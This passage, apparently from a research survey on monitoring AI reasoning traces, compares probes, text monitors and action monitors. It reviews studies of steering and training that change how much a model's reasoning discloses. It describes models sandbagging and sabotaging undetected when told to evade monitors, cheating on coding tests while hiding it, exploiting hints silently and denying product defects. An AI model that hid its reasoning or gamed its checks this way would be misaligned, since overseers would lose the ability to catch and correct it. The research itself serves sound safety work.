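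A probe can also give a warning before the model finishes reasoning. On s1.1-7B, the F1 of a probe trained on complete traces rose steadily from about 50, before any reasoning, to 75–80 at the end. Chan and colleagues suggest waiting for about half the trace. Stopping a response at that point would prevent the harmful answer, which an answer-only monitor can detect only after the model has written it.

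The probe's F1 of 50 before any reasoning is well above the 27 that guessing scored in the main comparison. Much of what the probe detected must have come from the request, since some requests are more likely than others to be refused. To learn what the reasoning contributes, we'd need to compare the probe with one trained only on the prompt.

Newer results are also mixed. With DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues' probe did much better than a text monitor on recall questions but not on hard science questions. A probe may be most useful when the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning and a text monitor has the least to read.

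### What the trace must add to the prompt

The prompt is as good a baseline for text monitors as it is for probes. If the traveller has asked for first class, a monitor can predict a first-class purchase without reading the trace. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, turn this into a theorem. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the trace and $Y$ the property we want to detect. The uplift $\delta$ is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees the prompt and the trace, minus that of the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt. They prove that

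$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

The conditional mutual information $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ measures how much the trace reduces our uncertainty about the property once we know the prompt. If it is zero, no monitor can gain anything from the trace. If it is 0.005 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms), even a perfect monitor can gain at most 10 percentage points of accuracy. At 0.5 nats or more, the bound no longer limits the possible gain, because it has reached 100 points.

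A trace can have a large effect on the output and still be useless to a monitor. If $O$ is the output, the part of the trace's information that can help the monitor is

$$I(Y;Z\mid X) = I(O;Z\mid X) - I(O;Z\mid X,Y)$$

The first term on the right is everything the trace reveals about the output. The second is what the trace reveals about the output beyond the property we care about, which doesn't help the monitor. If the travel assistant works out which train to take in its trace but never mentions the ticket class, the trace reveals a lot about the purchase but nothing about the commission. So even when a model needs written reasoning, a monitor may not be able to use that reasoning.

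Real monitors fall short of the best possible one for two reasons. A monitor may misjudge what the model will do after writing a given trace, perhaps because the trace uses private abbreviations. Anwar and colleagues call this the information gap. A monitor may also predict the output correctly but misjudge whether the output has the property, for example because the monitor doesn't know that the station requires ten minutes to change trains. Anwar and colleagues call this elicitation error and expect it to be the larger problem with current models. If so, a more capable monitor or a clearer definition of what to flag should help more than a trace that is easier to interpret.

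Using a copy of a model to monitor it removes, in theory, the information gap between monitor and model, but the copy might help conceal the original's misbehavior. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, include such collusion among the documented ways monitoring can fail.

The theorem assumes that the property depends only on the prompt and the output, so a perfect monitor of the output would gain nothing from the trace. It therefore doesn't show that reading the trace is better than reading the output, and the large advantage of reasoning-only monitors in OpenAI's study must have other causes. A real monitor of the output can overlook a cheat in a long program, even when the trace describes the cheat openly. Some of the properties also concern why the model acted, which a single output may not reveal. Where we can check the output almost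 perfectly, as with a spending limit on tickets, the trace adds little except an earlier warning.

### Results from later models

OpenAI's study described most of 2025's leading reasoning models as fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Some of their successors are less so. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitors, it could sandbag without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without the company's internal monitors catching it.

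These tests show what Astra can do when instructed, not what it tends to do. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, and saw no sign that it was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. A monitor that an instructed model can evade may still catch most accidental or careless misbehaviour, but it is much weaker against a model that is trying to hide something.

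Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models but still describes the model's reasoning as legible and informative. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now publish results for monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. On one set of sabotage tasks, Anthropic compares monitors with and without access to the reasoning. The companies use different tasks and measures, so readers can't use their figures to tell whose models are easiest to monitor.

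A monitor that reads actions instead has the same problem. AISI found that recent models, when told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

Astra's reported looped design may be part of the explanation, but the evidence is mixed. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* raised the number of loops in a 1.4-billion-parameter model from four to eight and told it to conceal that it had used an answer suggested by the user. The monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and also fell on science and engineering questions, but it changed little on the other five tasks. In general, looped models were no harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. The models tested were all far smaller than Astra.

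### Models that can control what their reasoning shows

A model can evade a reasoning monitor only if it can control what it writes in the trace. Researchers test this ability with harmless instructions, such as reasoning in capital letters, numbering every sentence or avoiding a particular word. Until recently, models followed such instructions much less reliably in their reasoning than in their answers. Astra scored 60.9% on OpenAI's test, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the trade news site Forkast. But Davies and Bearman report only a slight rise for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, and none for Gemini 4 Argon over Gemini 3.1 Pro once Google DeepMind accounted for the length of the reasoning.

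Low scores on tests of whether a model can control its reasoning may not be very reassuring. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that some models fail to follow instructions about their reasoning mainly because of how they begin it. Without special instructions, Qwen3-32B gave the word "Okay" a 99.89% chance of opening its reasoning, and telling it to write in capitals or in Spanish hardly changed that. When the researchers blocked its two usual opening words, its average compliance across eight instructions rose from 7.8% to 25.4%. Adding an example of compliant reasoning to the prompt raised it to 49.0%. Hiding something wouldn't require a model to change its opening word, so a test that depends on the opening can underestimate the model's control over the rest.

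The instructions also seem to test at least two different abilities. Across 12 models, those that were good at adding things to their reasoning or changing its style tended to be worse at leaving things out, which is closer to what a model would have to do to escape a monitor.

Van Deventer and colleagues then compared each model's control with its monitorability on six of OpenAI's evaluations. On the physics process evaluation, models better at avoiding a given word were less monitorable (a correlation of −0.55), while models better at additions and style were more monitorable (0.29 to 0.74). On the moral disputes, every kind of control correlated with higher monitorability, and other evaluations showed weak or mixed relationships. With only 12 models, even a correlation of −0.55 could easily be chance. A rise in control is therefore a reason to test the monitor again, but it doesn't show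 that the monitor has become worse. Those tests should use instructions to withhold the specific evidence the monitor needs, since avoiding an arbitrary word is much easier.

### A procedure for choosing

The choice should start with which event we need to catch and how early. The table lists starting points for some common cases.

| What we need to catch | What to read first | What else to add |
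|---|---|---|
| A forbidden action, such as an unauthorised purchase | The action, before it takes effect | The reasoning, for earlier warning |
| A cheat hidden in a long piece of work | The reasoning and the actions | Follow-up questions about suspicious cases |
| An improper reason for an acceptable-looking choice | The reasoning | Repeat runs with the suspected influence removed |
| A false claim to have finished a task | The answer, checked against the tool records | The reasoning |
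| A harmful answer, before the model writes it | The activations, if we have access and labelled examples | A text monitor on the reasoning |

Next, we collect test cases with known outcomes. For the travel assistant, these should include purchases that the commission influenced, ordinary purchases, and innocent ones that look suspicious, such as a first-class ticket the traveller asked for. If a monitor catches 80% of 100 bad cases, the margin of error on that rate is about 8 percentage points, so we can't tell two similar monitors apart with a much smaller set.

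We then run every monitor we could realistically use on the same cases, along with one that sees only the prompt. If the prompt-only monitor does nearly as well as the one that also reads the trace, the trace adds little. The text monitors should all use the same underlying model, or a difference between models could be mistaken for a difference between reading reasoning and reading actions.

Before comparing catch rates, we should adjust each monitor to flag the same small share of ordinary traffic. G-mean squared is not a substitute for this, because it doesn't account for how rare the bad cases are. Suppose the assistant makes 100,000 purchases a day and 100 of them are bad. The monitor that scored 0.76 would catch 80 but also raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. If it could still catch 80 while flagging only 0.1% of the good purchases, it would raise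 about 100 false alarms, which a small team could check.

The choice also depends on which cases each monitor catches. If a monitor that reads the reasoning catches 80 of 100 bad purchases, one that reads the actions catches 60, and 55 purchases are caught by both, the two together catch 85. Adding the action monitor is worthwhile if catching five more bad purchases justifies its cost and extra false alarms.

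Finally, we repeat the test after telling the model to hide its reasons from the monitor. If the reasoning monitor misses most of the bad purchases, we can still use it to find mistakes and study the model's motives, but we need a check on the purchase itself to block the harm. We should rerun the whole comparison whenever the model or its reasoning effort changes, and make sure the chosen monitor covers all the traffic it is meant to protect. After OpenAI's agents were involved in a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

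## Changing how much the reasoning discloses, by steering or by training

A monitor could detect the travel assistant's commission only because the assistant wrote about it. A developer can try to make such disclosures more common by steering the model while it writes or by training it. Training can also make them rarer, even when nobody intends it to.

### Steering a model to mention a cue

In *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026) found that reasoning models represent faithfulness, to some extent, as a direction in their middle and later layers. In their best result, steering along such a direction recovered monitorability in 46% of unfaithful traces, with side effects below 5%. Vectors built from text the models had not written worked about as well as those built from the models' own traces.

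Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested how far such gains extend. They gave Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong option. The cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata containing the answer, a grading function that revealed it, or a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to it. They tried all four cues on GPQA, but only the professor's opinion on MMLU and on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks.

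They also built the vector in four ways. The first was the usual difference of means between responses that mentioned the cue and responses that didn't. The second applied the same subtraction to responses written from a template. For the other two, the researchers adjusted the vector by gradient descent to make a chosen text more likely. One text mentioned the specific cue, and in the other the model only said it would consider any hints in the problem.

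Steering reliably increased mentions of the cue only in Gemma-3 12B. When the cue was the professor's opinion, steering raised the share of responses mentioning it by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. Averaged over the four cues on GPQA, the share rose by 7 points for this model and changed by about 1 point, up or down, for the two smaller ones.

The choice of method made little difference. On MMLU, the four vectors raised Gemma-3 12B's mentions of the professor by 24 to 28 points, and a vector built on one dataset or cue usually worked about as well on another. But on GPQA, where the researchers compared the vectors' directions, those found by gradient descent were almost at right angles to the other two. Several different directions may lead to disclosure, or this model may mention the professor more often on MMLU when pushed in almost any direction. Steering with a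 random vector of the same length would test the second explanation.

On MMLU, 29% of responses began to mention the professor under steering and only 3% stopped, which is some evidence against a general disturbance. On GPQA, 22% began and 16% stopped, which looks much more like disturbance. Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer separately for each setting (10 on MMLU and 15 on GPQA), so some of the difference between datasets may be due to the layer.

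The GPQA result also shows why a recovery rate can mislead. Without steering, 45% of the responses did not mention the professor. About 49% of those did with steering, and a study that counted only them would report that figure as its recovery rate, although mentions rose by just 6 points overall. Occhipinti and colleagues calculate their 46% from the unfaithful traces alone, so it isn't comparable with Nguyen's figures. Their low rate of side effects suggests that few faithful traces got worse.

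### Mentioning a cue and using it

A model can mention a cue more often without its reasoning becoming more faithful. It may mention a cue that had no influence on its answer. Steering could also draw the model's attention to the cue and so make it follow the cue more often. Suppose 30 of 100 responses follow a cue and 20 of those mention it. If steering makes 60 follow it and 40 of those mention it, mentions have doubled, but a third of the responses that follow the cue still don't mention it, and their number has risen from 10 to 20.

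Nguyen and colleagues therefore also measured cue use, the share of responses that chose the cued option, and hidden cue use, the share of those responses that never mentioned the cue. For Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, cue use rose only slightly, from 32% to 35%, while hidden cue use fell from 31% (about 16 of 51 responses) to 5% (about 3 of 56). The exact percentages are uncertain because the counts are small, but the fall is too large to be due to chance.

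We can combine their rates to see what happened to every 100 responses.

| Response | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the cued option and mentioned the cue | 22 | 33 |
| Chose the cued option without mentioning the cue | 10 | 2 |
| Chose another option and mentioned the cue | 40 | 56 |
| Chose another option without mentioning the cue | 28 | 9 |

Responses that used the cue without mentioning it became much rarer, which is what a monitor needs. The share mentioning the cue rose from 69% to 95% among responses that used it and from 59% to 86% among those that chose another option, and the second group accounted for more than half of the extra mentions. The vector evidently made the model mention the professor more often whether or not it followed him.

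A monitor that flagged every mention would catch more influenced answers but also raise many more false alarms. A useful monitor would have to check whether the model accepts or rejects the professor's opinion in its trace. The judge in this experiment didn't make that distinction. It counted any sign, anywhere in the response, that the model was aware of the cue.

On GPQA, the extra mentions were of little use to a monitor. With the same cue, Gemma-3 12B's mentions of it rose from 55% to 62%, but hidden use fell only from 39% to 37%. Nearly all the added mentions were in responses that did not choose the cued option, so the mention rate alone would make the intervention look more successful than it was.

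Choosing the cued option doesn't always mean the cue influenced the model. Without any cue, Gemma-3 12B answered 81% of its MMLU questions correctly. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, about 6% of its answers would match the cue by chance, so most of the 32% must be due to the professor.

It makes sense that steering left the model relying on the cue. The main vector came from comparing responses that mentioned the cue with responses that did not, whichever option they chose. Whatever makes the model trust a professor was probably present in both groups, so subtracting one group from the other would largely cancel it. The cue also stayed in the prompt, and the vector added no knowledge that would help the model reject the cue. Accuracy on MMLU even fell by 7 points.

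Disclosing a cue may also do little for the model's own reasoning. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models often leave a cue out because the sentences in a trace help produce the answer, and mentioning the cue wouldn't help. If so, we can make the model mention the cue without changing its answer. This is useful to a developer who wants to find out what influenced the model, but getting the model to ignore the cue requires a different intervention.

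Nguyen and colleagues steered every token the model generated, so they can't tell whether steering only the reasoning would be enough. We could find out with the five-condition test by counting separately, in each condition, how often the model mentions the cue and how often it uses it.

### Penalising what the trace reveals

We can switch steering off because it doesn't change the model's weights. Training does, so its effects on disclosure persist. Suppose we reward the travel assistant for completed purchases and subtract a point whenever its trace mentions the commission. It could avoid the penalty by ignoring the commission, or by still buying first-class tickets for the commission and leaving that reason out of the trace.

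*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, March 2025) studied models that cheated on coding tasks. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught the cheating better than one that read only their actions and outputs. But when training penalised reasoning that the monitor flagged, a model could learn to keep cheating while making it harder to see in its trace.

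Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write short Python programs that passed a set of visible tests while its reasoning evaded a monitor. They then picked a checkpoint where the model often cheated without disclosing it in its reasoning. Hidden tests identified 86.3% of its solutions as cheats, and the monitor caught 1.4% of them. Because they picked an extreme case, the result shows how completely training can remove evidence of cheating from the reasoning, but not how often it does.

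Very small models can learn the same behavior. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used reinforcement learning to make the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 exploit answer hints silently. The model scored 98% with hints and 38% without, but its reasoning never mentioned a hint and instead gave a plausible, made-up argument. Since the researchers trained the model to do this deliberately, the result is weak evidence about what ordinary training produces.

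OpenAI has responded to this risk by leaving the reasoning of its frontier models out of the reward. In a 2026 post about how well models can control their reasoning, Korbak, Carroll and Baker of OpenAI refer to an ongoing commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning.

### When grading the answer changes the reasoning

Leaving the trace out of the reward doesn't fully protect it. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) found that grading only the output can also obfuscate the reasoning. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so penalising the travel assistant for mentioning the commission in its answers may also make it mention the commission less often in its traces.

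This can also happen because the answer depends on the trace. A trace that never mentions the commission is less likely to lead to an answer that mentions it, so responses with such traces get higher reward on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the whole response, including the reasoning, so it can favour these traces even if the grader never reads them.

Both effects should be strongest when the grader penalizes answers for how they look. A grader that only checks whether the train arrives by 16:30 gives the assistant no reason to hide the commission. But Anwar and colleagues report that obfuscation learned from output grading has also spread to tasks outside the training, so a developer can't assume that a problem with one grader will be limited to the tasks it grades.

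Training can also widen the gap between the hints a model uses and those it discloses, even when it penalises nothing. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make models rely more on hints in the prompt without a proportional increase in disclosure. Undisclosed use can therefore grow simply because the model uses more hints.

### OpenAI's accidental grading

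In May 2026, Carroll, Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI disclosed that the company had accidentally broken its own rule by giving the language models that scored responses access to the reasoning during some of the training of recent models. OpenAI discovered this when it built a system to detect such errors and scanned earlier training runs. The error affected 1.5% of the training responses for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

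OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again saw no effect on monitorability. It did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw an early draft and published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern that the error would otherwise have caused.

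The remaining concern is that the training may have suppressed rare but important disclosures. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had expressed a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader had given lower scores only to those. Those traces would make up about 15 in every million training responses (the review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake). The model might learn to stop mentioning the desire, but the monitorability score would not change because it depends on other tasks. The review's author estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed something of this kind.

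The test of the graders can't rule this out. OpenAI found that graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without the reasoning agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. If those two disagreed on 3% of responses, an effect on 1% could go unnoticed. If the training run used ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, 1% of the affected 1.5% would still be 1.5 billion tokens.

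OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning. All but one applied this pressure to more training samples than were affected in training any of the released models, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured did not change. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties. A rare admission could be much easier to train away than a general habit such as sounding confident, so similar experiments on rare admissions would be more informative.

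Anthropic made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale when it exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function while training Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A separate error affected far fewer training episodes, mostly near the end of Opus 4.6's training.

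These percentages measure how much reasoning the graders could see, not how strongly they reacted to it. A grader that ignores the reasoning applies no pressure even if it sees every trace. The review of OpenAI's post also suggests that such accidents may matter less than two other influences, the spillover from grading outputs and the training of new models on text from older ones. That training can pass on whatever the older models had learned to leave out.

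### Answer-only training that raised monitorability

Reinforcement learning on answers can also make reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1-Distill-Qwen for 800 steps on different kinds of task. They rewarded only correct answers in the right format. In most of their tests, they put a hint in the prompt and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the hint had changed the answer.

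The table shows the change in g-mean squared, the monitor's score from 0 to 1, averaged over the two models. The early gain is the best improvement within the first 300 steps, and the late gain is measured from that peak.

| Training tasks | Early gain | Late gain |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
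| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Maths | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the benefit came early, and it depended on the training data. Training on science even made Qwen3-4B considerably less monitorable in tests on code and sandbagging. The figures are probably somewhat too high, since the best of several checkpoints will usually beat the starting model by chance. But chance can't easily explain why training on instruction following helped so much more than training on science.

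Instruction-following tasks also helped as a second stage. Xiong and colleagues trained models on the other three kinds of task for 600 steps, then on instruction following for another 600. Qwen3-4B reached a peak score of 0.639, compared with 0.542 for the version trained without instruction-following tasks. The smaller model reached 0.566, compared with 0.420. The two-stage models trained for 400 more steps than the versions without instruction following, which may account for some of the difference.

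The gains in monitorability came with a narrower range of responses and more attention to the prompt, but not with greater reliance of the answer on the reasoning. Better task performance did not explain them, because capability and monitorability often moved in opposite directions. The link to prompt attention fits the kind of test used, since a model that pays more attention to its prompt is more likely to mention a hint there. It won't necessarily be more open about influences outside the prompt.

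### When the reward contradicts the request

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* tested an influence of that second kind by training three models on rewards that contradicted the task. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the models earned rewards for exceeding it. In another, they had to score pairs of responses that people liked equally, and earned more for favouring the one written by Gemini. In the third, they earned rewards for programs that passed some tests but failed others.

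No reward depended on the reasoning. The models learned to violate the request in 87% of responses on average, compared with 5% for control models trained on the correct reward. A monitor that saw the request and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the violations. On the first task, a model could reason mainly about how to stay within the prompt's word limit and then write three times as many words as the limit allowed.

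To test whether the models were hiding a conflict they had noticed, the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt and trained again. Monitorability stayed low on average, even though there was no longer a stated limit to contradict. It was higher for one model, GPT-OSS 120B, which listed many topics to cover and so revealed that a long answer was coming. The simplest explanation is that the models reasoned about what the prompt told them, while the training had changed what they did with it.

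This also explains most of the disagreement with Xiong and colleagues. Their rewards matched the request, and the influence their monitor had to find was usually a sentence in the prompt, which the model could easily mention. In the misspecification study, the influence was a habit the model had learned in training, and it didn't appear in the prompt. The travel assistant's commission could be either kind of influence. If the commission is in the instructions, ordinary training may make the assistant more likely to discuss it. If the assistant has instead learned in training that first-class purchases earn more reward, it may reason only about comfort and arrival times.

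A trace can carry the effect of the training without stating the true aim. The researchers gave traces from the trained models to the original models, which had never learned to cheat, and had them write the answers. On the word-limit task, traces that never stated the true aim led to about as many violations as traces that did, since a long list of topics was enough to cause one.

### Training a model to disclose

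The same researchers developed a remedy that doesn't require knowing in advance what is wrong with the reward. After a first round of training, they showed a language model some responses with their scores and asked it to describe what the reward favoured. For the word-limit task, it correctly reported that exceeding the limit earned a high reward. They then trained the original model again with this description in half of the prompts. When they updated the weights, they left the description out of the prompts so that the model would learn to state the aim by itself.

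The monitor caught 85% of violations, up from 18%. The models still broke the request in 79% of responses, so the training mostly made them disclose violations rather than avoid them, as steering did in Gemma-3 12B. The training also caused some false alarms. On the task of comparing responses, control models that had learned the correct reward wrote about aiming for a tie, and the monitor flagged them.

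Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, trained models to explain how specific information in the prompt affected them. They paired ordinary questions with versions that added evidence, a suggested answer, or pressure to deceive or underperform. In one of their three methods, a copy of the model received extra instructions to explain the role of this information, and the model learned from the copy's responses. In another, the model wrote its own responses, and the copy supplied a target for each word of the reasoning.

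Their third method, reinforcement learning, grades the reasoning directly, as the penalties in Baker's experiments did, but the reward depends on whether the reasoning matches the answer. One judge reads only the answer and checks whether it shows the behaviour that the added information encourages. Another reads only the reasoning and checks whether it gives that information as the reason. The model earns 4 points if both judgements are yes, loses 2 if they differ, and gets 0 if both are no.

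Under this reward, the travel assistant would lose points if it bought a ticket to get the commission and concealed this, earn nothing if it ignored the commission, and earn the most if it bought the ticket for the commission openly. A developer who used this reward could therefore end up with an assistant that is more honest but takes the commission more often. Anyone who trains this way should measure cue use as well as disclosure, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

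Fu and colleagues tested the three methods on three models with three monitors, none of which had been the judge in training. Monitorability improved in all 27 combinations, though barely in some. Reinforcement learning on Mistral Small 3.2 produced the largest gain, raising the score from 46 to 76 out of 100 with one monitor. For Qwen3.5-9B, the gains were between 0 and 6 points.

They also checked that these gains didn't depend on OpenAI's generous scoring rule. In the earlier example, that rule gave a sensitivity of 0.85 to a monitor that flagged 60% of the D answers. Fu and colleagues prove that the rule gives an upper limit on sensitivity. The lower limit in the example is 0.43, because the monitor would have caught only 43% of the answers the hint caused if as many flags as possible fell on answers it did not cause. The score based on the lower limit also rose in 26 of the 27 combinations.

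All the tests involved known information in the prompt, much like the training examples. Fu and colleagues did not test whether the models would still disclose an influence when told to conceal it, or reveal a habit learned from a faulty reward. Their reward also can't be applied to an unidentified influence, because the judges must be told what to look for.

Anwar and colleagues avoid that requirement by rewarding a trace for being informative about whatever the model does next. For each prompt $x$, they sample $n$ traces $z_1, \dots, z_n$ with their outputs. The reward for trace $z_i$ and its output $o_i$, which has $|o_i|$ tokens, is

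$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log\frac{p_i}{\bar{p}_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the output $o_i$ after its own trace, and $\bar{p}_i$ is the average probability it gives to the same output after each of the $n$ traces. Suppose the assistant writes four traces and one of them leads to the one-word output "First". If that word has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.4 on average over all four, the reward is the logarithm of 2, or 0.69. If every trace would have led to "First" equally often, the reward is zero. No monitor takes part in this, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

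The model could cheat with a private code, such as ending a sentence with two spaces whenever it will book first class. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace. They also give no extra reward for improving the most informative quarter of each prompt's traces, so that training concentrates on the rest.

They applied the method to the small coding model that had learned to evade its monitor.

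| Coding model | Cheating solutions | Correct solutions | Cheats caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Trained without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Trained with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the penalty, undetected cheats fell from about 85 to about 17 in every 100 solutions, mostly because the model cheated less and in small part because detection improved. Anwar and colleagues call the first route replacement, in which the model reasons and behaves differently, and the second revelation, in which it behaves as before but discloses why. Without the penalty, the model cheated even less, but more than two thirds of its solutions were neither cheats nor correct, and the monitor raised many more false alarms.

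A second test used GPT-OSS 120B, trained on invented documents that taught it to deny product defects to customers and warned it about a monitor. It denied the defect in 55.6% of the relevant conversations before the repair and 24.5% afterwards. The monitor caught 39.5% of the denials before and 93.1% after. Behaviour and disclosure again changed together, which is good for safety but makes the method harder to compare with steering. Steering left Gemma-3 12B's behaviour almost unchanged and mainly altered what it wrote.

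The method also restored some of the monitorability lost when a model is trained to write shorter reasoning, which can remove the steps a monitor needs. On GPQA, it restored 56% of the monitorability that GPT-OSS 120B had lost, while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition maths, it restored only 24%. For the model with shortened reasoning, the share of traces containing at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 37% to 42%, an increase within the margin of error. The method made the traces more informative, but there is only weak evidence that the answers depended on them more.

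Anwar and colleagues also tested the method on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that nobody had deliberately damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, text monitors and a probe all became better at predicting from partial traces whether the model would respond safely. On HarmBench, one of the three sets, a text monitor's F1 score for safe responses rose from 62 to 77 out of 100, and the probe's rose from 80 to 87. The researchers haven't yet shown that the gains survive further training or hold in a stronger model that has learned to conceal something without anyone intending it.
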